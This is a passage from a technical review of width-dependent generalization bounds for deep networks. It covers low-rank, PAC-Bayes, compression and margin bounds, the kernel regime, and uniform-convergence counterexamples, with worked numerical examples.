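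The width still multiplies the effective dimension. In the MNIST experiment with nine hidden layers, where the covering bound rose about fivefold from the narrowest network to the widest, Li and Xu's measure fell by a quarter:

| | Width 64 | Width 512 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank entering the 3rd weight matrix (out of 2,048) | 2,048 | 2,019 | 1,009 |
| Effective rank entering the 4th (out of the width) | 61 | 85 | 59 |
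| Effective rank entering the 10th (out of the width) | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Sum over layers of (inputs + outputs) × effective rank | 14.8 million | 15.8 million | 17.7 million |
| Li and Xu's complexity measure | 64.3 million | 53.2 million | 48.0 million |

The later layers use about a dozen directions at every width. But the sum in the fourth row of the table, which multiplies the reported ranks by the layer sizes, rises with width. The complexity measure therefore seems to fall because the average logarithm per direction drops from about 4.4 to 2.7, not because the network has fewer relevant weights. If the ranks stayed at their values for 4,096 units, doubling the width again would raise the sum by about 30%.

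The first two weight matrices, whose sizes never changed, contribute more than half of the sum at every width, so the experiment is a weak test of what happens when a whole network gets wider.

The measure is also far too large to guarantee anything. Dividing 48 million by the 60,000 training images and taking the square root gives 28, before constants. The falling measure implied a small improvement with width, but the measured gap showed no trend.

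There are two more gaps between the theorem and these numbers. First, the unconditional version uses the features of the whole data distribution, which nobody can observe. A version that uses only the training data also requires the training features to capture the important directions of new data, and Li and Xu leave open how to verify this. Second, they replaced M with a product of spectral norms in the experiments.

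Their residual networks on CIFAR-10, which vary in depth but not width, show why that replacement matters. In the three deepest, the reported effective rank of the images entering the network is zero. Taken literally, this would mean that setting the first layer's weights to zero hardly changes the output. But these networks misclassify only about 6% of test images, so either the measurement is too coarse to distinguish them from a constant function, or the product of norms understates M. The second explanation is plausible because a residual connection carries a signal past layers with small norms.

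### Unequal noise in the PAC-Bayes bound

In the original PAC-Bayes proof, the explicit factor √h comes from adding the same amount of noise to every weight. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* lets the noise differ between weights and between directions. A "sensitivity matrix" describes how strongly noise in each direction changes the output. The proof derives a closed form for the noise that minimizes the KL divergence while leaving the predictions intact. It also replaces the inequality for the spectral norm of a random matrix with inequalities for the lengths of random vectors.

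A simple calculation shows how unequal noise across units can affect a bound's dependence on width. Let w_j be the incoming weights of unit j, and add noise with standard deviation τ_j to each of them. For an input of length 1, the expected squared length of the resulting disturbance is Σ τ_j². Suppose the margin allows this sum to be at most T.

- With equal noise, τ_j² = T/h, and the KL divergence is h‖W‖_F²/(2T).
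- The best unequal noise makes τ_j² proportional to the length of w_j. The KL divergence is then ‖W‖₂,₁²/(2T).

The (2,1) norm from the covering bound replaces the explicit h. As with the covering bound, the gain is large if most of the weight is in a few units and disappears if all rows have the same length, as they roughly do in a wide layer with random starting weights. The calculation also overstates the benefit of unequal noise, because the real proof needs noise that is harmless for every input and a prior that does not depend on the trained row lengths.

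Noise that varies across input directions could help more. If the features never use some direction, noise there does no harm and can be large, so the weights in that direction add almost nothing to the bound. Li and Xu use the same reduction, and it depends on the features in the same way.

The framework paper describes its bounds as comparable to or tighter than earlier ones, and recovers several of them as special cases by assuming different structures for the sensitivity matrix. It does not list independence of width among the gains. Unequal noise alone is no reason to expect a smaller bound for a wider network.

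### Compressing the network

Researchers have obtained bounds below 1 for large networks by compression. Before seeing the data, fix a code that assigns a string of bits to each possible network, with no string the beginning of another. Give a network with a string of b bits a share 2^{−b} of the failure probability δ. These shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every network in the code satisfies

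gap ≤ √( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The small Inception network that Zhang et al. trained on CIFAR-10 has 1.65 million weights. Storing them at 32 bits each takes 53 million bits, which gives a bound of about 19. If someone could compress the network to 8,000 bits without losing accuracy, the bound would be 0.24.

A compression bound depends on width only through the length of the code. Storing a rank-r layer takes a number of bits proportional to hr, which again grows with the width h. But the random starting weights need not add to the code's length, because the random seed can be fixed in advance. This removes the starting weights more completely than the norm bounds do. If a fixed number of parameters can describe what training changed, the code need not get longer as the network gets wider. The bound improves with width only if wider networks compress to shorter codes, which has to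 be measured because the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, object that such a guarantee covers the compressed network, not the original. They point to Lotfi and colleagues' bounds for the language models GPT-2 and LLaMA2. These bounds combine quantization (storing weights with fewer bits), fine-tuning and compression, and the modified network may make different mistakes from the original.

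### A bound for unmodified networks

Than and Phan propose a bound that applies to a trained network without modifying it. They divide the space of possible examples into K regions and count the training examples in each. Their computable bound on the true error is the training error plus terms that depend on these counts, on n and on the failure probability. Neither the weights nor the width appears in it. They report values below 1 for 30 ImageNet networks with up to 600 million weights. For one large vision transformer with a validation error of 0.2, the bound is 0.3.

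A bound that adds the same amount for every network can't explain why one width generalizes better than another. More seriously, the theorem is supposed to hold however the model depends on the training data, and random labels show that it does not. For 50,000 examples spread evenly over 25 regions and a failure probability of 2%, the added terms total about 0.61. The Inception network that memorized random labels had a training error of 0, so the bound would limit its test error to about 0.61, but its test error was 0.90.

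The proof appears to go wrong in a step that treats the trained network as fixed and averages over training sets, which is valid only if the network was chosen independently of the data. The reported values for ImageNet may well be above the true errors, but the theorem does not guarantee it. A plain average over images the network has not trained on is enough to estimate the error, and 50,000 such images determine it to within about 0.007 at 99% confidence.

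## Why might a wider network learn a simpler function?

Low-rank and compression bounds improve with width only if training happens to produce lower ranks or shorter codes in wider networks. Other theory gives a reason to expect wider networks to be simpler, in the sense that they can fit the data at the same margin with smaller weights.

### Adding a unit that does nothing

A wide network can copy a narrower one by giving its extra units zero weights, so the smallest weight norm needed to fit the data at a given margin cannot increase with width.

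Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, put this in terms of a normalized margin, which is the smallest margin over the training examples after all the network's weights are scaled by one common factor so that their squares add up to 1. The largest normalized margin that any network of a given architecture can reach is called γ*. By the padding argument, γ* never falls when a layer gets wider.

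For a ReLU network with L layers and one output, a network that reaches γ* satisfies, with high probability,

true error ≤ order of B / (γ* × L^{(L−1)/2} × √n) + smaller terms.

This is the Frobenius bound of Golowich and colleagues with the norms filled in. If the squared Frobenius norms of L layers add up to 1, their product is largest when all layers are equal, and then it is L^{−L/2}. The bound's own depth factor of √L turns this into L^{−(L−1)/2}. The width h appears nowhere, so a wider architecture has an equal or better bound. (The formula seems to reward depth, but γ* tends to shrink in deeper networks.)

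The bound need not keep improving as the network widens. With one hidden layer and one output, the best margin γ* must stop rising by n + 1 units, where n is the number of training examples. Each unit's outputs on those examples form a point in n-dimensional space, and the network's scores are a weighted combination of such points. By Carathéodory's theorem, any such combination can be written with at most n + 1 points and no more total weight. For 50,000 training images, units beyond the first 50,001 cannot improve the best margin.

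### Why training need not find that network

The padding argument concerns the best network of a given width, but training has to find that network. Wei and colleagues proved that a very weak penalty on the sum of squared weights is enough for this, if training reaches the global minimum of the penalized loss. As the penalty strength λ goes to zero, the normalized margin at that minimum approaches its maximum possible value, γ*.

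A penalty on the squared weights favors networks with larger margins because the scores are homogeneous in the weights. In a network with L layers, multiplying all weights by a number a > 0 multiplies the scores by a^L. If the squared weights add up to R² and the normalized margin is γ, the loss is about e^{−γR^L}. In a two-layer network, a loss of e^{−10} requires R² = 10/γ, which is 100 for γ = 0.1 and 50 for γ = 0.2. Both networks fit the data equally well, but the one with the larger margin has half the penalty.

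Without a weight penalty, the random starting weights can make the normalized margin shrink as the network widens. Suppose a one-output network with standard initialization and h hidden units reaches a margin of 1 on every example while its weights barely move. Its normalized margin is then about 1/(4√h), even after we rebalance the two layers as favorably as possible. This falls from 0.022 at 128 units to 0.0014 at 32,768 units, although the best possible margin does not fall.

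Longer training increases the margin even without weight decay, but very slowly. At 32,768 units, the squares of the first layer's starting weights sum to about 65,536. If training adds weights with a normalized margin of 0.01, then by the time their squares reach the same sum, the scores are about 655 and the loss is about e^{−655}. Neyshabur and colleagues stopped their 2018 width experiments much earlier, at a loss of 0.01.

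Wei and colleagues tested the penalty on 200 synthetic examples with 20 inputs each, labelled by a network with 10 hidden units. They started the weights at variance 1, which is large, and trained for 20,000 steps with λ = 0.0005 and with λ = 0. Training error reached zero within 50 steps. Over 20 trials, the penalized networks ended with larger normalized margins and better test accuracy. The unpenalized networks changed few of their activation patterns (which units are on for which examples), which suggests that they had hardly moved from their starting point.

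In a second experiment they varied the width, always with some weight decay, from 16 to 1,024 units on synthetic data and from 64 to 32,768 on MNIST. Test error fell and the margin rose as the networks got wider, though on MNIST they trained only one network per width and the results were noisier. This agrees with the theory but is not a clean test of it. On the synthetic data the weight decay was so weak that, acting alone over 80,000 steps, it would shrink a weight by only about 15%. That is too little to remove the influence of the starting weights, so these networks were probably still some way from the global minimum.

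Whether gradient descent can reach the global minimum is a separate problem. Wei and colleagues proved that it can for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, in a number of steps polynomial in the input dimension and the inverse of the desired accuracy. Their proof requires activations smoother than ReLU and adds a step to gradient descent that, informally, resets a tiny fraction of the units at random. That fraction is exponentially small in the input dimension, so a finite network would need exponentially many units for the reset to affect even one.

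### Small weights and long feature vectors

A smaller weight norm is not by itself evidence of a simpler function. A short calculation using **minimum-norm interpolation** shows this. Minimum-norm interpolation chooses the shortest weight vector that fits the training data exactly, which is the solution that gradient descent from zero finds in a linear model.

Suppose there is one training example, with target 1 and p features that all equal 1. To fit it, the weights must add up to 1, and the shortest weight vector that does this gives each feature a weight of 1/p. Its length is √(p × 1/p²) = 1/√p, while the length of the input is √p. At p = 10,000, the weight vector has length 0.01 and the input has length 100.

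The bound for linear functions uses the product of the lengths of the weight and feature vectors. This product is 1 at every p, which matches the prediction for an input of all ones. If we had scaled each feature by 1/√p, both lengths would have been 1 at every p. The weight norm fell only because of how we scaled the features, so a claim that norms fall with width means little unless we also know how the length of the feature vectors changes.

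The extra features in this example were copies of a useful one. Now suppose that they are useless. Take 1,000 examples whose first feature equals the label, +1 or −1, and add k features that are independent random signs. Formulas from random-matrix theory give the minimum-norm solution for k > n:

| Extra features k | Length of weights | Length of input | Product / √n | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
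| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 0.71 | 45 | 1.0 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 100 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 101,000 | 0.10 | 318 | 1.0 | 46% |

The weight norm falls tenfold while the test error climbs almost to chance level. The product reflects this failure by jumping to a useless value as soon as there are enough random features to fit the labels without the real feature, but it doesn't distinguish between the last three rows.

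A padding argument holds for linear models too, because the model can give a new feature zero weight. But the new feature still lengthens every input vector, so the bound can get worse. Wei and colleagues point out that neural networks avoid this problem. Their bound multiplies the weights by the length of the raw input x, which does not depend on h, and a hidden unit adds to the bound only through its own weights. The padding argument therefore helps when the features are learned. If the hidden layer stays at its random starting values, the features are fixed and the bound can get worse with width, as in linear models.

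### Double descent with the norm on the axis

*Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines how the double-descent curve changes when it is plotted against the norm of the trained weights instead of the number of weights.

They study two models, both trained with squared error. One is linear regression. The other is a random-feature model, which is a network with one hidden layer whose incoming weights stay at their random starting values:

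f(x) = (1/√h) × Σ_j a_j φ(x, w_j).

Training changes only the output weights a_j, either by ridge regression, which penalizes their squares, or by taking the minimum-norm solution. The factor 1/√h keeps the length of the feature vector about the same at every width, so in this model the norm of the output weights does follow the product that matters.

Random-matrix theory supplies formulas that the test error and the squared norm approach when the model and the dataset are large. For the minimum-norm solution with more features than examples, the squared norm is

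N = N_∞ × h/(h − n),

where N_∞ is its value at infinite width. With 100 examples, N is 11 times N_∞ at 110 features, twice N_∞ at 200 and 1.11 times at 1,000. The test error (beyond the noise in the labels) is a constant plus λ_n × N, and λ_n depends on the data distribution and on n but not on h. So the test error and the norm fall together in a straight line as the model gets wider, with most of the gain coming soon after the threshold.

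The curve of test error against the norm has two branches. With fewer features than examples, the test error first falls and then rises as the norm grows, which is the classical U-shape. In the second descent, once features outnumber examples, the norm shrinks as more features are added, and the test error falls with it along a nearly straight line. For data with a power-law spectrum, this line lies below the curve for narrow models, so wide models do better at the same norm.

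Wang and colleagues state this last advantage as a general finding, but their formula for linear regression with equally important features contradicts it. Suppose there are 500 features, the true weight vector has squared length 10 and the noise has variance 1. At a squared norm of 20, the test error is 10 for the model with fewer features than examples and 11.7 for the one with more. Both models have the same number of features, but the overparameterized one has fewer examples (about 458, against 550), so it is expected to do worse. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about width.

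A smaller norm does not always mean a smaller error. With the best ridge penalty in the same linear setting, the test error equals the squared length of the true weight vector, minus N. With more data, the weights are shrunk less, so the norm rises and the error falls.

They also trained real networks with one hidden layer, on 4,000 MNIST images with 20% of the labels randomly corrupted. They ran 2,000 epochs at each width and repeated every run ten times. The test loss showed the usual double descent. The measures behaved very differently:

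- The sum of squared weights and the spectral complexity kept rising with width, so plotting the loss against either of them reproduced double descent.
- The squared distance from initialization rose up to the threshold and then fell gently, with signs of a later rise.
- A path norm that adds up squared products of weights rose and then fell, and the plot looked like the one for random features.

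The path norm is the success in this list, but the lesson of the all-ones example also applies to it. If h identical units each supply 1/h of the output, the sum of squared products shrinks like 1/h even though the function is the same. The factor of h in the bound cancels this decrease, as it did in the 2017 experiments of Neyshabur and colleagues. Random-feature theory shows that wide models can be simpler by a measure that a bound could use, but the experiments don't establish this for trained networks.

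### Fitting noise without much harm

In the random-feature model, the minimum-norm solution fits every label exactly, including its noise, and can still predict well. Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks*, describe **benign overfitting** as fitting the training data perfectly and still doing well on test data. In linear regression, whether overfitting is benign depends on how the variance of the inputs is spread over directions.

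Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, and its inputs have 10 strong directions with variance 1 each and 100,000 weak directions with variance 0.0001 each. The strong directions determine the target.

1. The weak part of each input has squared length 10, and the weak parts of two different inputs are almost perpendicular. Each training example therefore has a nearly private direction, and the model can fit that example's noise there.
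2. A new input barely overlaps with any of these private directions. The memorized noise adds an error of about n divided by the number of weak directions, or 1% of the noise variance.
3. Estimating the 10 strong weights from 1,000 noisy examples adds about another 1%, as it would in ordinary regression.
4. The weak directions also take over a little of the real signal. They do so in proportion to their total variance of 10, compared with n = 1,000, so the strong weights shrink by only about 1%.

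Width matters in the second step because extra features spread the noise across more weak directions. With only 2,000 weak directions and the same total variance, the memorized noise would add an error about as large as the noise variance.

This fails in the table of useless features, where each useless feature was as strong as the real one. With 10,000 of them, their total variance was ten times n, and they drew away most of the signal. Overfitting is benign only if the extra directions are numerous, individually weak, and small in total variance compared with the number of examples. Adding width does not ensure these conditions, which depend on the data and on what the new features compute.

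### Very wide networks that barely move

Norm bounds also do not show whether training finds a network with both small norms and small training loss, an objection Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018) raise in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*. For sufficiently wide networks, theorists can analyze training closely enough to answer this question.

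Close to its starting weights W₀, a network is almost a linear function of its weights:

f(x; W) ≈ f(x; W₀) + (gradient of f at W₀) · (W − W₀).

The gradient depends on x but not on the trained weights W, so its entries are fixed features, one for each weight. Training is then linear regression on these features. If it runs until it fits the data, it finds the solution closest to W₀. This is minimum-norm interpolation again, with the distance from initialization as the norm. The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of the gradients for two inputs, and in the limit of infinite width it is deterministic and stays constant during training. A network that behaves this way is in the **kernel regime**, also called lazy training.

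Wide networks enter this linear regime under neural-tangent scaling because a small change to each of very many weights is enough to change the output. The length of the features and the total distance the weights must move in training are about the same at every width, so their product, which linear bounds use, does not grow with h. More width only makes the linear approximation more accurate.

Theorems of this kind require a minimum width instead of penalizing width. Allen-Zhu and colleagues train only the hidden weights of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, using gradient descent on one example at a time. They compare it with the best network in a class of smaller networks with smooth activations. If the width exceeds some polynomial in the complexity of that class and 1/ε, the trained network's loss on new data, averaged over training, is within ε of the best network's loss. As the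 width increases, the number of examples needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the width.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues see this as a reason width improves test error. A wider network can perform about as well as a richer class of target functions with almost no extra training examples. The proof relies on most hidden units keeping their initial on-off pattern, which happens only if the weights barely move.

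Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, proved a sharper result for networks of any fixed depth. They use squared loss, inputs of length 1 and activations such as the hyperbolic tangent, and keep the output weights fixed. The error beyond the unavoidable noise is at most of order

n^{−2s/(2s+q)},

up to logarithms. The number s measures how smooth the target function is relative to the kernel, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how many directions the kernel uses. The theorem requires 2s + q > 1. The rate is minimax-optimal, which means that no method can achieve a faster one for all targets that satisfy the same conditions.

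The proof compares the trained network with its linear approximation, then with the kernel of the finite network, and finally with the kernel at infinite width. Let t be the learning rate times the number of steps. The squared difference between the predictions of the network and those of the infinite-width kernel is at most of order d × t⁴/h, apart from logarithms and a factor that grows exponentially with depth. Training stops at t of order n^{1/(2s+q)}. Keeping the difference below the target rate then requires a width of order

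d × n^{(2s+4)/(2s+q)}.

The exponent is always above 1 (it is 2.5 for s = 1/2 and q = 1), so the width must exceed the number of training examples. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 examples and 3,072 inputs, the formula gives more than 10¹⁵ units, ignoring constants. This is probably far more than necessary. In an experiment with five-dimensional inputs and 64 to 512 units per layer, Zhou and colleagues found that wider networks followed the kernel more closely, moved less from their starting weights and had test errors closer to the kernel's.

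Two features of the theorem limit how far it applies to overparameterized networks in practice. First, it assumes that training stops early, so the network need not fit its training data, and early stopping provides some of the regularization that a norm penalty would. Second, extra width only brings the network's predictions closer to the kernel's, so if the kernel predicts badly, a wider network in this regime will too.

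### The cost of fixed features

In the kernel regime, the features hardly change during training, and Wei and colleagues constructed a problem in which this increases the number of training examples needed. Each input has d coordinates. The first two are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1) with equal probability, and the label is +1 in the first two cases and −1 in the others. The remaining coordinates are random signs unrelated to the label.

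Four ReLU units solve the problem by computing |x_1| − |x_2|. This function has a margin of 1 on every example, and the product of the two layers' Frobenius norms is 4. The inputs have length √(d − 1), so the norm bound is of order √(d/n), and a number of examples proportional to d is enough. Wei and colleagues prove this for the global minimum of the weakly penalized loss, at any width of four or more units.

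The neural tangent kernel of the same architecture gets a constant fraction of new examples wrong unless it has at least on the order of d² training examples, or about a million when d = 1,000. A rough explanation is that the kernel treats all input directions alike. The label equals x_1² − x_2², which involves only two of about d²/2 possible products of coordinates, but the kernel cannot concentrate on those two and has to learn about all of them. Infinite width does not help, because the lower bound applies to the infinitely wide kernel.

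Results on real images also support this. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite test accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 77% for an infinitely wide tangent kernel and 96% for a residual network. Only the residual network learns features, but the two also differ in architecture, so feature learning may not account for the whole difference.

Theorems about lazy training may explain why very wide networks converge but not how they learn features, as Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Zhou and colleagues list guarantees with substantial feature learning as an open problem. Width does not force a network into the kernel regime, however. Mean-field models, which describe a wide hidden layer by the distribution of its units, allow features to evolve (*Error Analysis of Deep Learning*). The infinite-width theorem of Wei and colleagues is a mean-field result.

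Allen-Zhu and colleagues also went beyond the linear approximation for networks with two hidden layers. In their proof, so many units switch on or off that the initial pattern of active units no longer describes the network, and the two layers interact. The number of training examples needed again depends only weakly on width. To get this result, they added a form of weight decay and an explicit penalty that keeps the weights spread evenly over the units.

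## Can a bound over a whole class of networks explain generalization?

Besides staying flat as networks get wider, a bound that explains generalization should fall at about the same rate as test error when a network of fixed size trains on more examples. The VC bound always falls with more data, because it depends on the number of examples n only through the factor 1/√n. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that norm-based bounds can rise with more data. They also constructed learning problems in which uniform convergence cannot explain generalization, whatever norm is used to define the class.

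### More data, larger bounds

Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected ReLU networks of depth five, with 1,024 units per layer, on MNIST training sets of different sizes. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which bases each step on a small random batch of examples. Here each batch was a single example, and the learning rate was 0.1. Training stopped once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, so the bounds can use γ = 10 at every n. As n grew:

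- The test error fell like n^−0.43.
- The distance from initialization grew at least like n^0.4.
- The product of the spectral norms grew like n.
- The covering and PAC-Bayes bounds grew at least like n^0.68.

These exponents are roughly consistent. Both bounds multiply the product of spectral norms by how far each layer moved relative to its spectral norm. If five layers contribute equally to the product's growth, each spectral norm grows like n^0.2, and the relative distance grows like n^0.4/n^0.2 = n^0.2. Multiplying by the product, which grows like n, and dividing by √n gives n^0.7.

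The width was the same in all of these runs, so the number of weights did not cause the growth, and removing width from the bounds would not remove it. Nagarajan and Kolter had themselves recommended the distance from initialization in 2017 as a way to avoid the bounds' dependence on width, but it turned out to grow with n, almost as fast as √n.

The size of the effect depends on how the network is built and trained. The last column of the table shows what the exponent implies for a training set 16 times as large.

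| MNIST experiment | Test error | Bounds | Bounds with 16 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1,024, batch size 1 | n^−0.43 | n^0.68 | 6.6 times as large |
| Same, with γ set to the median margin | n^−0.43 | n^0.48 | 3.8 times as large |
| Width 128 | – | n^0.94 | 13.5 times as large |
| Width 2,000 | – | n^0.79 | 8.9 times as large |
| Batch size 32 | n^−0.44 | n^−0.23 | about half as large |
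| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^−0.35 | n^−0.066 | 17% smaller |

With batches of 32, the bounds do fall as n grows, but with an exponent only about half that of the test error. At a fixed 16,384 examples, reducing the batch size raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude while the test error fell slightly. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that the noise in small-batch updates pushes the weights further without making the predictions worse. The one-hidden-layer row includes the main term of the 2018 bound by Neyshabur and colleagues, which was supposed to handle width well. That bound also rose with n in a smaller two-class task that Nagarajan and Kolter describe on the Locus Lab blog, with 1,000 hidden units and batch size 1.

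They checked a less drastic explanation, that the starting weights were a poor reference point, by training from the same starting weights on two independent training sets. The distance between the two resulting networks also grew with n. Every network on the straight line between them had the same test error as the endpoints. The region of good networks that SGD can reach therefore gets larger with more data, so a bound based on the region's size gets worse even though the test error of the networks in it does not.

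Another possibility was that the networks raise their scores sharply close to each training example, which would inflate the training margins without changing the predicted classes. The average training margin would then stay well above the average test margin. On MNIST the difference shrank like n^−0.33 and was much smaller than 10 for large n, so this effect explains little of the problem.

### A classifier that memorizes noise and still generalizes

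A linear example shows how weights can grow with n while the test error stays tiny. Each input has two parts:

- The **signal** part has a few coordinates. It equals 2u for one class and −2u for the other, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n.
- The **noise** part has D coordinates, which are independent normal random numbers with variance 32/D. Its squared length is about 32, and it is unrelated to the label.

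The weights start at zero. For each training example, the learner takes one gradient step of size 1 that raises the score of the correct class. Write the labels y_i as +1 or −1. The final weights are

w_signal = 2n × u and w_noise = Σ y_i × (noise of example i).

The classifier is right when the label times the output is positive. With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the signal contributes 2n × 2 × |u|² = 4 to this product for every input. For a training example, w_noise contains that example's own noise, which adds its squared length, 32. The noise of the other examples is almost perpendicular to it and adds a random number of typical size 32√(n/D), or about 1.

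| Input | Signal | Own noise | Other examples' noise | Classifier is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | +4 | +32 | about ±1 | right |
| New example | +4 | none | about ±1 | wrong about 4 times in 100,000 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | +4 | −32 | about ±1 | wrong |

The classifier has memorized the noise in every training example. This does not hurt its predictions on new examples, because their noise is new. But the memorized noise lengthens the weight vector, whose length is 6√n. With inputs of length 5.7 and margins of about 36, the bound for linear functions is 6√n × 5.7/(36√n), or about 0.95, regardless of the number of training examples n.

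### Why choosing a smaller class does not help

A limit on the norm admits many classifiers that this learner would never produce, so a class that excludes them might give a better bound. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore considered the smallest class that could work. A bound only has to hold with probability 1 − δ, so we can ignore some training sets, as long as their total probability is at most δ. The class then contains only the classifiers that the learner produces from the remaining training sets. The bound must hold for every pairing of a classifier in the class with a remaining training set.

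Take a training set S, reverse the noise in all its examples, and call the result S′. Normal noise is symmetric around zero, so S′ has exactly the same distribution as S. If we draw S at random, four things could spoil the argument:

1. We set S aside. The probability is at most δ.
2. We set S′ aside. The probability is again at most δ, because S′ has the same distribution.
3. The classifier trained on S has a true error above some small ε. The probability is at most δ if D is large enough.
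4. The classifier trained on S gets some example in S′ right. The probability is at most 2δ/3.

The probabilities of these events add up to less than 4δ, so for δ up to 1/4, none of them happens for at least one S. The classifier trained on S belongs to the class, and the bound must hold for it on S′. Its true error is at most ε and its error on S′ is 1, so the bound is at least 1 − ε. This is true even if every classifier in the class has a true error below ε.

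Excluding the bad data sets does not solve the problem, because each classifier has its own bad data set and we must exclude the same collection, with probability δ, for all classifiers. Nagarajan and Kolter show that bounds assigning a separate value to each classifier fail for the same reason.

The argument depends on the guarantee being two-sided. On S′ the classifier's error is much higher than its true error, which is the opposite of overfitting, so a guarantee that only limited how far the true error can exceed the training error would not have to cover this case. But the usual proof techniques control both directions together. PAC-Bayes bounds are normally stated in one direction, and Nagarajan and Kolter prove that these are also nearly vacuous in their examples.

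They also proved the result for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations, in which training changes only the output weights. For this network, the number of noise dimensions has to grow only like log n, whereas the linear example needs slightly more than n.

### Two spheres

Real data has no separate noise coordinates, so Nagarajan and Kolter ran an experiment without them. The inputs were points in 1,000 dimensions, spread evenly over two spheres centered on the origin, with one class at radius 1 and the other at radius 1.1. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on training sets of 4,096 to 65,536 examples, using a batch size of 64, until 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell like n^−0.5, where n is the number of training examples.

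The bad data set consists of every training point moved straight outward or inward onto the other sphere and given the other label. It has the same distribution as the original training set, and the network got every point in it wrong, even when there were about 60,000. The rest of the argument is the same as in the linear case.

In two-dimensional slices through the input space, the boundary between the classes bulges so far near a training point that both spheres lie on the same side. Near a random new point, the boundary mostly runs between the spheres, as it should. The bulges rarely affect new points because they are small and the space is large. A training point and its copy on the other sphere are 0.1 apart, while two random points are about 1.4 apart.

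Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD finds similar solutions in deep networks generally, with a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny irregularities. The MNIST experiments show that existing bounds have the wrong dependence on n. This does not establish the conjecture or prove that every uniform convergence bound must fail on MNIST. Proving such a failure for images would require a way to turn a training set into an equally likely one on which the network fails. This is easy for spheres and normal noise because we know their symmetries. Nagarajan and Kolter also say that their results do not rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay.

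### Applying uniform convergence to a simpler predictor

In the linear example, we could simply delete w_noise. The remaining classifier has only a few weights, so an ordinary bound works for it. Nagarajan and Kolter object that such a bound does not fully explain why the original classifier generalizes. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, made this idea into a general method. For a learned predictor f and any simpler "surrogate" g,

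gap of f = [true error of f − true error of g] + [gap of g] + [training error of g − training error of f].

On average over training sets, uniform convergence only has to control the middle term. Other arguments must handle the rest.

They tested the method on a problem modelled on the 2019 construction. The inputs are random strings of N bits, and the label depends on whether more than half of the bits are 1. The learned classifier is wrong only on the inputs made by flipping every bit of a training input. It makes no training errors, and with n training inputs its true error is at most n/2^N. Uniform convergence fails because the data set of flipped inputs is as likely as the original one, and the classifier gets every input in it wrong.

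Negrea and colleagues build the surrogate by replacing the first k bits of each training input with random bits, redrawn for every prediction. The surrogate misclassifies an opposite only with probability about 2^−k. It has the same true error on average and almost no training error, and its class does have uniform convergence. For n = 1,000, N = 100 and k = 20, the bound on the average gap is about 0.014.

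A similar argument applies to minimum-norm linear regression with many more features than examples. Negrea and colleagues prove that no class containing the learned predictor with probability above 2/3 has a useful two-sided guarantee. As a surrogate, they use the predictor that the same method would learn from noiseless labels. Uniform convergence holds for the surrogate's class under the conditions for benign overfitting, and they separately calculate how much fitting the noise hurts prediction.

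Choosing g is hard. A surrogate that ignores the data has no generalization gap on average, but the whole difficulty then moves to the other two terms. In the examples, the designers knew which part of the learned function was noise, but nobody knows how to separate noise from signal in an image classifier. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that these repairs need either a surrogate predictor or a restricted problem setting. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) derives its bounds from surrogates that can be certified. Compression bounds also rely on a surrogate, since their guarantees apply to a simplified version of the network.

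### Counting only functions that fit the data

The 2019 argument evaluates a classifier on a data set that it gets wrong. If training always ends with zero training error, such pairs are irrelevant, and a bound could cover only the functions that fit the training data. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, showed that this restriction is enough for linear regression with normally distributed inputs. With high probability, every weight vector of length at most B that fits the training data exactly satisfies

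true squared error ≤ (1 + a small correction) × B² × (average squared input length) / n.

B must be at least the length of the true weight vector. For the bound to be useful, we also need to know how short a perfect fit can be. If the inputs have enough weak directions, the minimum-norm solution has length at most about

(length of the true weights) + σ × √(n / average squared input length),

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. Inserting this into the bound gives roughly (σ + |w*| √(T/n))², with w* the true weights and T the average squared input length. As T/n shrinks, the limit approaches σ², the lowest error that any predictor can reach. If an input has a few strong directions, a refined version leaves them out of T.

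Koehler and colleagues' result explains benign overfitting by the norm alone, without following the algorithm. Their bound covers all solutions with small norm, and it is about 21% higher for a solution whose norm is 10% larger than necessary. The result is consistent with Bartlett and Long's 2020 theorem, which rules out tight bounds based only on the learned predictor and the sample size n, because Koehler and colleagues also use the fact that the training error is zero.

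The correction contains a constant, and the proof shows only that it is at most 66. If it is that large, then with ten strong directions, as in the earlier example of benign overfitting, the theorem applies only when n exceeds about 43,000. The proof also assumes normally distributed inputs, and Koehler and colleagues leave deep networks as an open challenge.

Deleting w_signal from Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier and keeping the memorized noise gives a shorter weight vector that still fits every training example but misclassifies half of all new ones. The good classifier has a margin of 36 with weights of length 6√n, and the bad one has a margin of about 32 with weights of length 5.66√n, so their ratios of margin to length differ by only 6%. A norm bound with a constant of 2 or 10 in front cannot distinguish them. In problems like this one, whether a bound explains anything therefore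 depends on the constants, which most of the theory ignores.

### When no bound can be tight

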